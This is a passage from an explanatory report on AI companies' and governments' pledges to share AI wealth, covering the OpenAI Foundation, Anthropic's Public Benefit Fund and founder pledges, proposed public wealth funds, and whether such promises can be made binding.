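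The wording of a tax filing has little legal force. The nonprofit's formal purpose is in its certificate of incorporation, which California's memorandum left unchanged. But the shorter wording makes it harder to accuse the company of failing, because outsiders could try to measure whether it kept a promise to spread benefits evenly.

In June 2026 OpenAI stated that the gains from AI should be widely shared, and it has proposed a public wealth fund. Such statements and proposals don't by themselves oblige a company to pay anyone, whereas the cap, whatever it was worth, was a term in contracts that investors had signed.

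### What the Foundation has spent

When the restructuring closed, OpenAI announced that the Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to health and curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce the risks of AI. It did not give a date for spending the money.

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it as the largest charity in the United States by assets. It gave away about $41 million that year. Nearly all of this went out in a single round of grants in December, which gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations, an average of about $195,000 each. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes these grants as unrestricted, meaning the recipients could decide how to use them. The Foundation followed them with another $9.5 million and committed $50 million more to the same fund for 2026.

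In March 2026 OpenAI announced a larger sum, saying the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, some of it towards the $25 billion. By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

A billion dollars is a lot for a charity with a newly hired staff, but it is only about 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion. American law requires private foundations to spend roughly 5% of their assets every year, which here would be over $8 billion. The rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which does not count as a private foundation. The Foundation would also have trouble following such a rule now, because nearly all of its wealth is in shares of a company not yet listed on a stock market. A listing would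 make the shares easier to sell, but every sale would reduce the Foundation's part in any later gains.

Some of the spending may help OpenAI as well as the public. Not For Private Gain says, for example, that a programme preparing workers for unemployment by teaching them to use ChatGPT would bring the company customers. Claude Corps may do the same for Anthropic. The group also fears that the Foundation will avoid funding research that might expose risks in OpenAI's own models. The grants so far are too recent for anyone to tell whether either is happening. If the Foundation continues to spend $1 billion a year, and all of it counts towards the original $25 billion pledge, fulfilling the pledge will take 25 years.

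## What has Anthropic promised, and who decides where it goes?

The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI and can dismiss the company's directors. Anthropic, by contrast, owns its Public Benefit Fund, which holds shares in the company. Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged to give away most of their wealth, and the company adds shares of its own when employees donate theirs. By Anthropic's count, these promises cover roughly 20% of its shares, but some are much more binding than others.

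### The founders' pledge

Each co-founder has promised to donate 80% of his or her wealth, nearly all of which is presumably Anthropic stock. According to the revised prospectus, as reproduced by Financial Express, each held between 241 million and 246 million ordinary shares on September 30, 2026, including some stock options, and together they held 1.70 billion. At the IPO price of $83, their shares were worth about $141 billion, so the pledge would come to about $113 billion. The Fund's shares were worth about $70 billion at the same price.

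The founders' pledges are the largest promise and the least certain. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* describes them as non-binding and gives no date beyond "eventually", so nobody could sue a founder who gave less or waited thirty years. A founder could also fulfill the pledge by moving shares into a foundation they run.

The founders could keep their promise without losing control of the company. Each can sell or give away 98% of the stock they held at the IPO and still have a vote on how to use the founders' special share. For a founder with 243 million shares, the remaining 2% is about 4.9 million shares, worth about $400 million. The rule removes one reason for founders to hold on to stock, but it applies equally to a founder who sells and keeps the money. Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the IPO for some $280 million, according to Freedom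 Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026). That was less than 2% of what each held.

### Matching employees' donations

When a longer-serving employee donates shares to charity, Anthropic donates three more for each one. It matches newer employees' donations one for one. If an employee on the higher rate donates 1,000 shares worth $83 each, the charity receives $332,000, of which the employee gave $83,000. Business Today reported that about half of the staff take part.

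Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that employees made before September 30, 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The article cites TechCrunch estimates that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company could add about $53 billion, or $2.30 for every dollar pledged. At that ratio, roughly two-thirds of the pledged value would qualify for the higher matching rate.

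Anthropic's commitment to match employee donations looks much firmer than the founders' pledge. The company treats it as an obligation and has already recorded a $2 billion charge for it. But Anthropic adds its shares only when employees donate theirs, so the total depends on how many of them follow through.

Employees choose the charities. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where donations do the most good. These gifts may be very valuable, but they are not aimed at people like the translator whose pay fell by $4,500. Some donations may go first to donor-advised funds, accounts from which a charity makes grants on the donor's recommendation. American law sets no deadline for those grants, so the money can stay there for years.

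### What the Fund owns, and who owns the Fund

Anthropic made the first 5% for the Fund conditional on stockholder approval. The stockholders presumably agreed, because Anthropic has since issued the Fund 846,840,960 shares, according to Mint. That is 5% of about 16.94 billion, which was probably Anthropic's fully diluted share count before the IPO, including shares that employees may receive later.

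The Fund received a fixed number of shares, so the IPO has already diluted its stake. Freedom Bunker's figures add up to about 18.1 billion fully diluted shares after the offering. When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks managing it had bought another 147 million. On that count, the Fund owns about 4.6% of the company.

The Fund is a limited liability company owned entirely by Anthropic, so putting shares into it is much like moving money between one's own bank accounts, which doesn't give the money away. American accounting rules don't treat shares held by a company's own subsidiary as outstanding. Other stockholders start to bear the cost only when the Fund sells shares or gives them to someone else. Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own stock through a subsidiary, so the Fund's shares are unlikely to give anyone a vote while it holds them.

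The usual alternative is a charity that qualifies for tax exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Such a charity must use its assets for charitable purposes even if it closes, and state attorneys general can intervene if it doesn't. Anthropic chose a company instead so that it could adjust between different forms of giving. This flexibility is a real advantage, because a charity can help people in hardship but would have difficulty sending cheques to every translator in the country regardless of need.

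Anthropic does not need to own the Fund for it to be flexible, however. It could have given the same kind of company to independent trustees with a written purpose, and they could have paid the translators too. Unless Anthropic has agreed to rules that prevent it, it can also use the flexibility to give less, give later or take the shares back. It could be strongly tempted to do so. According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments, nearly all for computing, fall due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. That is almost exactly what the Fund's shares were worth at the IPO price.

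Anthropic has ruled out using the Fund's equity for lobbying or political gifts in any country. This is stricter in one respect than charity law, which allows charities a limited amount of lobbying, but Anthropic set the rule itself and the law does not require it. The rule doesn't cover the company's other money, so Anthropic could still make gifts like the $20 million it gave in February 2026 to Public First Action. That group has ties to two political committees that back candidates who favour AI safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026).

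Little money can be credited to the Fund so far. UA.News reports that the Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers, but Anthropic described that sum in its October announcement as already committed. Counting it towards the Fund would fail the additionality test. Anthropic also gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco in November, but a company representative told TechCrunch that the money did not come from the Fund.

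### How the stake could grow

Anthropic's board can add another 2% for every 50% rise in the share price above a baseline, which UA.News reports is the IPO price of $83. The board could therefore make the first addition at about $124.50. The shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, so they would have had to rise another 40% to reach that price.

The table shows the effect of three rises, starting from 18.2 billion fully diluted shares. It assumes that each rise starts from the last one, so the steps compound, and that each addition is new shares equal to 2% of the existing total. It leaves out any other new stock, which would shrink the Fund's percentage.

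| | Share price | Fund without additions | Fund with every addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the IPO | $83 | 4.6%, $70 billion | 4.6%, $70 billion |
| After one 50% rise | $124.50 | 4.6%, $105 billion | 6.5%, $151 billion |
| After two | $186.75 | 4.6%, $158 billion | 8.3%, $296 billion |
| After three | $280.13 | 4.6%, $237 billion | 10.1%, $550 billion |

By the third rise Anthropic would be worth more than $5 trillion, and over half of the Fund's value would depend on the board having approved all three additions. The other stockholders could easily afford the additions, because their shares would have more than tripled in price and the new stock would reduce each holder's percentage of the company by just under 6%.

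Published accounts differ on whether the rises compound. Mint refers to "each successive 50% rise", which suggests they do. UA.News measures each rise from the IPO price, which would put the steps $41.50 apart, with the second at $166 and the third at $207.50. Anthropic's October wording fits either reading.

The difference becomes large if the company does well. If the share price rose tenfold, to $830, the board would have had five chances to add shares with compounding, and the Fund could own about 14% of the company. With equal steps, the board would have had eighteen chances, and the Fund could own about a third. Compounding seems more likely, because few investors would have bought shares under a formula that could give a fund a third of the company.

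In October, Anthropic also described the trigger as a rise in the company's value, while Mint describes it as a rise in the share price. If Mint is right, a rise in value that comes only from selling new shares doesn't count, just as it doesn't under OpenAI's warrant.

Anthropic defends the design by comparing it with executive pay. Some companies give their chief executives more stock as the company passes milestones. "We are instead directing that equity to the public benefit," Anthropic wrote, as quoted in Qazinform's *Anthropic pledges shares for public good*. The comparison is fair about where the shares go, but an executive's award is usually a contract, so the executive can sue if the company passes the milestone and refuses to pay. The Fund has no such right, because the additions are at the board's discretion, and the Fund would in any case have to sue its own owner. The first addition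 would be worth about $45 billion, and a board that needed the money for chips could decline to make it.

### Does it come to 20%?

Anthropic says that the Fund, the founders' pledges and the matching programme will together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good, before any additions to the Fund. The reported figures allow a rough check. The table uses the probable pre-IPO count of 16.94 billion shares because Anthropic made its claim in October. Its figure for the employees' own donations is TechCrunch's $23 billion divided by a share price of $95.

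| Promise | Shares | Part of the company before the IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Founders, 80% of their holdings | 1.36 billion | 8.0% |
| Public Benefit Fund | 0.85 billion | 5.0% |
| Shares reserved for matching | 0.55 billion | 3.2% |
| Employees' own pledges | 0.24 billion | 1.4% |
| Total | 3.00 billion | about 18% |

The result is close enough to "roughly 20%" that the claim looks honest, and employees may have made further pledges after September. The figure is between 16% and 17% of the larger share count since the IPO. All of this would be worth about $285 billion at $95 a share.

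The total combines promises of very different strength. Nearly half is the founders' non-binding pledge. Another quarter or so is the company's match and the employees' own gifts, which depend on what individual employees do. The Fund already has its shares, but Anthropic owns the Fund. No named group of people outside the company could demand any part of the 20%. Business Today cautions against reading the figure as a fifth of Anthropic's revenue or as cash that recipients already have.

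### Who elects the board

Anthropic owns the Fund, so whoever controls Anthropic ultimately controls the Fund. Anthropic's five classes of stock separate voting from ownership much more than is the case at most listed companies. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft of the prospectus filed two days before trading began, describes the rights of each class.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
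|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Yes | None on general matters |
| F (one share) | The founders' company | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | A few limited matters |

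The general vote elects three of the seven directors. The founders decide by majority how to cast their special share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so any four of the seven founders can fill all three seats even if every other stockholder objects. Their ordinary shares also carry votes. Public investors therefore cannot elect a single director without the founders' support. The founders' special vote stays the same size even if they reduce their stake in the company. If all seven sold or gave away 98% of their shares, the most the rules allow, they would keep a majority of the general vote while owning about 0.2% of the company between them.

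The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors, although one of those seats needs an additional approval. The Trust has held its present rights since February 2026. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) describes it as a group of experts in AI and ethics who would gain the power to choose a majority of the board over time. Morley is a law professor at Yale, Berger and Simmerman are corporate lawyers, and all three advised Anthropic on the Trust's design.

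NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. They can replace the four directors they elect, and a board majority could then dismiss him. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Neil "Buddy" Shah, who made his career in global health, chairs the Trust. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Ben Bernanke, who ran the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, has also joined.

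Only the trustees can elect new trustees, by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. The Trust has five positions, but one was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus, so three votes were enough to choose a new trustee. The trustees must notify the board's nominating committee in advance. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq usually requires the committee to be independent, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic counts as one because the Trust elects most of its board.

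### Who would decide on a grant

Suppose someone proposes spending $5 billion of the Fund's money on workers who have lost income to AI. Unless Anthropic has written other rules for the Fund, the company's managers would decide, subject to its board. The Trust's four directors could outvote the founders' three if the board decides by simple majority. But directors don't take orders from whoever elected them. They owe their duties to the company, and because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they must also consider its stated purpose and the people its conduct affects.

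Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. A director could sincerely conclude that $5 billion would benefit humanity more if spent on safety research than if paid to translators, and more still if spent on chips. Trustees with no shares choose most of the board, so Anthropic's structure favours decisions made for humanity's benefit more than an ordinary company's does. But it gives translators no way to argue for themselves. The company looks for trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and reserves no place for workers or anyone else the Fund might help.

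The largest outside stockholders have little say by this route either. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the outstanding stock and Google 13.4%, but none of those shares carried a general vote. Both may still have influence as suppliers, because their contracts cover matters such as when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner, who describes these contracts, stresses that their existence doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

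Anthropic defends this structure by arguing that ordinary stockholders would push it to put profit first. In its filing, it called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warned investors that it might make decisions that hurt its financial results. The company also worries about authoritarians gaining control of AI, and founders with a majority of the general vote can block a hostile takeover. Once most of the founders are gone and their special share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups elected in different years, which makes a quick takeover harder.

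This is a reasonable defence against stockholders who think the company gives away too much. A listed company whose investors could replace the board might well cut back the Fund in its first bad year. But if the founders and the Trust's directors came to think the Fund was too expensive, the structure would equally protect their decision to cut it. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that the interests of the Trust and the founders may differ from those of other stockholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. The interests of the Trust and the founders may also differ from those of the Fund's intended recipients, who have even less power than the stockholders, since stockholders can at least sell their shares.

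Giving the shares away at once would remove much of this discretion. Sultan and Shah reported that Elon Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic, recommended "giving the shares directly to the public". If the Fund's holding were divided equally among Americans, each would get about two and a half shares. Anthropic could not take those shares back, but it also could not direct more help to the people who had lost the most.

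Anthropic said in October that it would publish more about the Fund's governance in the coming months, along with a report on its progress towards its mission. The most useful addition would be a rule that the company cannot change alone, such as a minimum amount the Fund must pay out each year. The OpenAI Foundation has no such minimum either, but a state attorney general has the power to question it about this.

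## Should the public own part of the AI companies?

Anthropic owns the fund that holds its 5% pledge, and most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's board. A public wealth fund would instead hold shares for a whole population, under rules that lawmakers set, and would spend the returns or pay them out. In 2026 OpenAI, President Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders all backed some kind of public stake in AI companies, but they disagreed about its size and what the public should do with it.

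### Altman's proposals

Sam Altman had suggested something similar in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. He expected AI to do more and more of the work that people are paid for, moving income from workers to the owners of companies and land. He therefore proposed a yearly tax of 2.5% on the market value of companies above a certain valuation, paid in shares, and on the value of land, paid in cash. Every adult citizen would get an equal part of the proceeds. Altman assumed that American companies and land would roughly double in value within a decade, and estimated that each of 250 million adults would then receive about $13,500 a year.

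The levy on companies adds up over time. The public would have received about 5% of a company after two years, about 22% after ten, and half after 28.

OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026 in a 13-page policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which also floated taxes on automation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Its proposed Public Wealth Fund would give every citizen a stake in both AI companies and the firms that use AI. OpenAI did not say where the money would come from, leaving that for policymakers and AI companies to work out together, Noema reports. OpenAI called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and acknowledged that the gains might end up with "a small number of firms like OpenAI," according to The Decoder.

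In July the Financial Times reported a more specific plan. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Altman had discussed giving the US government 5% of OpenAI and wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share. The government would pay nothing for the shares. The reports named Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible contributors, but Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* notes that there was no sign any of them had agreed. The 2021 levy would have collected the same 5% in about two years and continued after that.

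### Trump, Sanders and Musk

In February 2025, Trump ordered work on an American sovereign wealth fund, a public wealth fund owned by a national government. In June 2026 he suggested that the government take stakes in AI companies, but the White House did not say how much it wanted to own or how it would use its shares, Fortune (2026) reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the equity into Trump Accounts, investment accounts that the government sets up for children.

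Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, went much further. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales. Companies that reached that level later would also owe the tax, according to Newsday (2026). Large companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI operations so that the public got half of those, Quartz (2026) reports. An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund, which Sanders expects to be worth $7 trillion, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The money would go to dividends, housing and other public needs.

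The threshold in the Sanders bill would be a problem for new companies. A company would owe nothing at $199 million in AI sales but a 50 percent stake at $201 million. Investors who expected a start-up to pass the threshold would expect their own stake to be halved, so the start-up would have to sell them about twice as large a share to raise the same money. A congressional report in August also warned that the bill could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). Opponents could argue, for example, that the government would be taking property without paying for it.

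Elon Musk's plan to give shares to children doesn't need a government fund. His company SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer formerly called xAI, went public in June. When Anthropic announced its own fund in October, Musk promised to give one of his SpaceX shares to "every kid in America" in 2027. The shares would have been worth close to $11 billion at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public*. In November SpaceX agreed to give each child a second, newly issued share.

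Both shares will go into Trump Accounts. SpaceX planned to transfer its share in December 2026, and Musk is to transfer his after mid-June 2027, when he is free to sell or give away his stock. Families can't sell the donated shares for five years, according to International Business Times Australia's *Elon Musk Pledges SpaceX Shares To Every Active Trump Account*. At the November price of about $127, two shares are worth $254 per child. If they grew by 7% a year, a newborn's shares would be worth about $860 at 18.

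The gift is modest for SpaceX and Musk. The 70 million new shares would be about 0.5% of the company, and the 70 million from Musk would be about 1% of the 6.42 billion shares he held in June. But his pledge is clearer than most about who gets what and when, and neither he nor SpaceX can redirect the shares once they are in the children's accounts. The pledge does nothing for adults. The translator whose pay fell by $4,500 would get two SpaceX shares only if she had a child, and she couldn't spend them.

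### What has become law

By early December 2026 Congress had not created a public fund to own shares in AI companies or passed any of the other proposals. Sanders had no official cosponsors when he released his bill in June. Bills lapse when a new Congress begins, so he will have to reintroduce it in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) judged in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what the party would do about AI. Any bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

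Congress created the Trump Accounts in a law that Trump signed in July 2025. Children born from 2025 to 2028 qualify for a one-time $1,000 from the federal government. Swai reports in *Musk pledges 2 SpaceX shares per American child* that nearly 70 million accounts exist and that the government opened most of them automatically. The accounts invest in the stock market, so children who have them will own small pieces of whichever AI companies are listed.

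The government has also been buying stakes in companies without new legislation. The White House realised that a sovereign wealth fund would need an act of Congress, so it began building a portfolio one deal at a time, according to *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato counted deals with 41 companies, 22 of which had only been announced. The largest is a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. In November Trump said he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers depend on, but was concerned about legal problems such as insider trading, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

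### How Alaska's fund works

Altman's July proposal took the Alaska Permanent Fund as its model. Alaska's constitution requires the state to put at least a quarter of its income from oil and mineral royalties into the fund. The legislature can't spend that money, only what the fund earns by investing it in shares, bonds, property and other assets around the world. A separate law limits yearly withdrawals to 5% of the fund's average value over recent years.

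The fund holds more than $80 billion. A 5% withdrawal from $80 billion is $4 billion, or about $5,400 for each of 740,000 Alaskans. The 2026 dividend was only $1,200 because the legislature uses most of the withdrawal to pay for schools and other public services. Alaskans benefit from those services too, but even when citizens are promised cheques from a fund, most of the money may end up paying for government.

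Alaska owns most of the land the oil comes from, so the royalties are payment for something the state sells. It receives them in cash, which it can spread over thousands of investments. A federal AI fund would start with shares in a few competing companies in one industry, several of which lose money. Fortune (2026) adds that the value of OpenAI's gift would be uncertain until the company had a market price, and that the proposals did not specify who would run the fund or whether it would vote its shares.

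### What 5% would be worth

At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5% of the company is worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of 340 million US residents. The table compares this with larger funds, using the IPO prices of Anthropic and SpaceX, about $1.5 trillion and $1.77 trillion, and assuming that every fund pays out 5% of its value a year, as Alaska's does.

| Fund | Total value | Value per resident | Payment per resident per year |
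|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX | $206 billion | $606 | $30 |
| Sanders's fund, as he values it | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 |
| Alaska's fund, per Alaskan | $80 billion | $108,000 | $5,400 |

Alaska's fund is worth more than 800 times as much per person as the OpenAI stake would be. A national fund of the same size per person would need to hold about $37 trillion.

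Suppose a yearly payment starts to matter at $1,000, which was Alaska's dividend in 2025. Paying that to every US resident would take $340 billion a year, so the fund would need $6.8 trillion if it paid out 5% a year. The next table shows how much the AI companies would have to be worth in total for the fund to make that payment, a smaller one, and one that would replace the translator's lost pay.

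| Payment per resident per year | Companies' total value if the public owns 5% | If the public owns 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $13.6 trillion | $1.36 trillion |
| $1,000 | $136 trillion | $13.6 trillion |
| $4,500 | $612 trillion | $61.2 trillion |

A 5% stake could fund a $1,000 payment only if AI companies were worth more than the world produces in a year. With a 50% stake, they would need to be worth $13.6 trillion, close to the $14 trillion that Sanders's estimate implies. So a 5% stake can't provide a basic income, or anything near it, unless AI companies become many times more valuable.

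The fund could help each recipient far more if it paid only people who had lost work. If 1 million people shared the OpenAI stake, each would get a single payment of $42,600. But somebody would have to decide who qualified, and it is often hard to prove that a person lost a job because of AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to pay large dividends soon, so for years the fund would have to sell shares to make its annual payments. These sales would not shrink the fund's wealth as long as its shares gained more than 5% a year on average. In a bad year, the fund would have to sell more shares to make the same payment.

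### Shares, taxes and pensions

The federal government already takes 21% of companies' taxable profit through the corporate income tax. A company that earns $100 pays $21 in tax and keeps $79 for its stockholders, and a 5% stake would entitle the public to $3.95 of that. Raising the tax rate from 21% to 25% would bring in another $4. The stake and the tax increase are nearly equivalent in the long run because a share's price depends on the profits investors expect.

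Taxes and public shares differ in when they bring in money and how easily they can be undone. A company that makes no profit pays no income tax, but a public fund can sell its shares in that company today if investors believe in its future. That is a strong reason to prefer shares while AI developers are spending everything they earn. A later Congress can cut a tax rate, but it can't take back shares that the public has already sold or distributed. A tax is better at reaching every company, since it applies to new companies and to those unwilling to give up shares. But companies can lower their taxable profit by moving it abroad, which doesn't reduce the stake of a stockholder in the parent company.

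A tax on the use of AI would bring in money even while developers made losses. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, floated a "token tax" that might take 3% of the revenue from each use of a model. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of about $68 billion a year, 3% would raise about $2 billion, or $6 for each US resident. The company would probably pass some of the tax on to its customers, including shopkeepers who use AI to answer questions. By making AI more expensive, the tax might slow the replacement of workers a little, but it would also raise the price of the useful things AI does.

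Amodei has also written that taxes on AI companies could fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, according to Quartz. Such an income would take far more than a 3% tax. After the November elections, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed tax incentives for people who learn to use AI, along with more employee ownership and profit-sharing. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that these measures would not require companies to share the wealth they gain from automation, according to Playtech's *OpenAI ar vrea să influențeze politicile pentru alegerile prezidențiale*. Another drawback of employee ownership is that people who lose their jobs to AI are no longer employees.

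Many people will own part of the AI companies anyway, through pension funds. If Anthropic made up 2% of an American stock fund, a saver with $50,000 in the fund would own $1,000 of Anthropic. That is about five times the value of an equal share of the company's whole 5% pledge. A worker with no savings would own none, and Noema reports that the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of all equities. Pension savers pay the market price for their shares, so they gain more than an ordinary return only if AI companies do better than investors expect. A government that bought AI shares with borrowed money would be in the same position. The public is certain to gain only if it gets the shares for less than they are worth, at the expense of the existing owners.

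### Paying when unemployment rises

Anthropic's June 2026 framework ties stronger measures to higher unemployment, with steps at 5%, 10% and an unprecedented level. The Windfall Clause instead depends on a company's profit. OpenAI's April paper also included safety nets that would expand automatically.

Unemployment is a better trigger than profit for people who need help soon, but it is imprecise. The US rate reached 10% in 2009 and stayed above 5% for about seven years after the 2008 financial crisis, for reasons unrelated to AI. Workers in an ordinary recession need help too, so a false alarm at 5% might do little harm if the first measures were modest. The trigger can also miss people who need help. The translator still has a job, but at lower pay, so she isn't counted as unemployed. Hundreds of thousands of people in a few occupations could also lose their jobs without raising the national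 rate by half a percentage point.

A public fund could use such a trigger by holding its shares until unemployment reached a set level. At 10% unemployment, about 17 million Americans would be out of work, and the $206 billion fund in the table could give each of them a substantial one-time payment of about $12,100.

### The state as owner and regulator

A government that owns part of a company it regulates has a conflict of interest, because it profits when the company does. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes this conflict as one of the main concerns about the plan. The concern is practical, because the US government had delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 only days before the July report. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that with government ownership "the referee now has a personal stake in the teams." Douglas Holtz-Eakin,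 a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, asked what happens if the Pentagon owns stock in one supplier and a competitor offers a better price.

The conflict grows with the size of the stake. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% holding would lose about $4.3 billion, which would hardly change the decision of a government that spends about $7 trillion a year. Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion if all its companies fell by 10%, and a government might hesitate to cause that. Altman's suggestion that all the leading developers give the same share would remove one reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic, but the government would still have a reason to protect the leading companies from newcomers and free models.

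The government could reduce the conflict by holding nonvoting shares in a fund with independent managers, as many supporters of a passive fund want. That would defeat much of Sanders's purpose, since he wants the public to have enough influence to slow AI down. His commission could use its votes to do that, but a future administration could appoint its own people to the commission and use the same votes to speed AI up or punish a company it disliked.

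A government can separate control over a company from a share of its profits. In 2025 the Trump administration obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives it a veto over certain company decisions but no share of the profits. Congress can also regulate AI companies without owning them. A non-voting stake for income, with separate laws for safety, seems better than one set of shares that has to serve both purposes.

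### What a company might get for its gift

Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. OpenAI had a motive in July, when the government could delay its products and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a commentary, describes the offer as a way to ward off a backlash against AI and win favour with the Trump administration. It adds that 5% is either hype or far too little to cover the damage.

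Owners who give away 5% of a company break even if the gift makes the company about 5.3% more valuable, because they keep only 95% of it. At OpenAI's size, that is an increase of around $45 billion. Friendlier rules, faster approvals or more government contracts could plausibly be worth that much, in which case the gift would cost the owners nothing.

The public would still have its $42.6 billion, whatever the donor's motives, but the government might weaken its rules in return for the gift, and voters are less likely to notice weaker rules than a dividend. A law requiring the same contribution from every company above a certain size would be much safer, because no company could then offer its shares in return for a favour. A private negotiation between one company and one administration is the worst way to set up such a fund, even if the terms look generous.

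### Who bears the losses

AI companies could fall sharply in value. Sanders argues that the companies, not the federal government, would then bear the losses. This is right in the narrow sense that the public would have paid nothing for its shares and so couldn't lose money it had put in. By contrast, the government gave up billions of dollars for its stake in Intel.

People can still be hurt by losing a payment they have come to rely on. If the government promised everyone $1,000 a year and the fund lost half its value, lawmakers would have to cut the payment, raise taxes or borrow. They might also be tempted to rescue the companies to save the dividend. Alaska reduces this risk by investing widely and basing withdrawals on the fund's average value over several years. OpenAI's April paper also called for diversified investments, but a fund that receives only AI shares would have to sell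 most of them to diversify.

AI shares would still work partly as insurance, like the proposed AI Growth Bond, because they would probably be worth most if AI replaced a lot of workers. If the AI boom collapsed, the shares would lose value, but fewer people would have lost their jobs to AI. The shares would fail as insurance if the collapse caused a recession, because many people would be out of work while the shares were worth little.

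### Payments to one country's citizens

Nearly all of these plans are for Americans, although AI companies have customers and affect jobs almost everywhere. A child needs a Social Security number to receive Musk's shares, but a parent's immigration status doesn't matter, according to Mint's *SpaceX to donate one share each to active Trump Accounts*. OpenAI wrote in its April paper that the solutions "must ultimately be global," but the paper focused on the United States.

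Other countries could set up their own funds. In November 2026 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, asked two ministries to study an AI wealth fund and said he agreed in principle with Sanders's idea, according to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians*. His government has not explained who would pay for it. Malaysia can tax AI services sold there and set conditions for companies that want to build there, though it has no power to demand half of OpenAI's stock. As part of a $15 billion investment, Google agreed to spend 600 million ringgit on water supply infrastructure and to train 1,000 Malaysians in advanced AI.

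## Can a promise to share gains be made to bind?

Most promises to share the gains of AI cost a company very little until it becomes extremely profitable. By then it has far more to gain by breaking its promise, and more money for lawyers and lobbyists.

Suppose a developer promises the public 10% of any enormous profit. The developer has a 10% chance of earning $500 billion, in which case it will owe $50 billion. The promise immediately attracts researchers and reassures politicians, which is worth $8 billion to the company. If the company later breaks its promise, the backlash from staff, customers and lawmakers will cost it $20 billion.

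| | Gain today | Cost later, if the profit arrives | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises and pays | $8 billion | $50 billion | +$3 billion |
| Promises and breaks its word | $8 billion | $20 billion | +$6 billion |
| Promises nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The promise is worth making even for a company that means to keep it. But once the $500 billion arrives, the company already has the promise's benefits, and breaking it saves $30 billion. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a government that says it will never build flood defences for a flood plain. People build houses there anyway because they expect the government to protect them once the houses exist.

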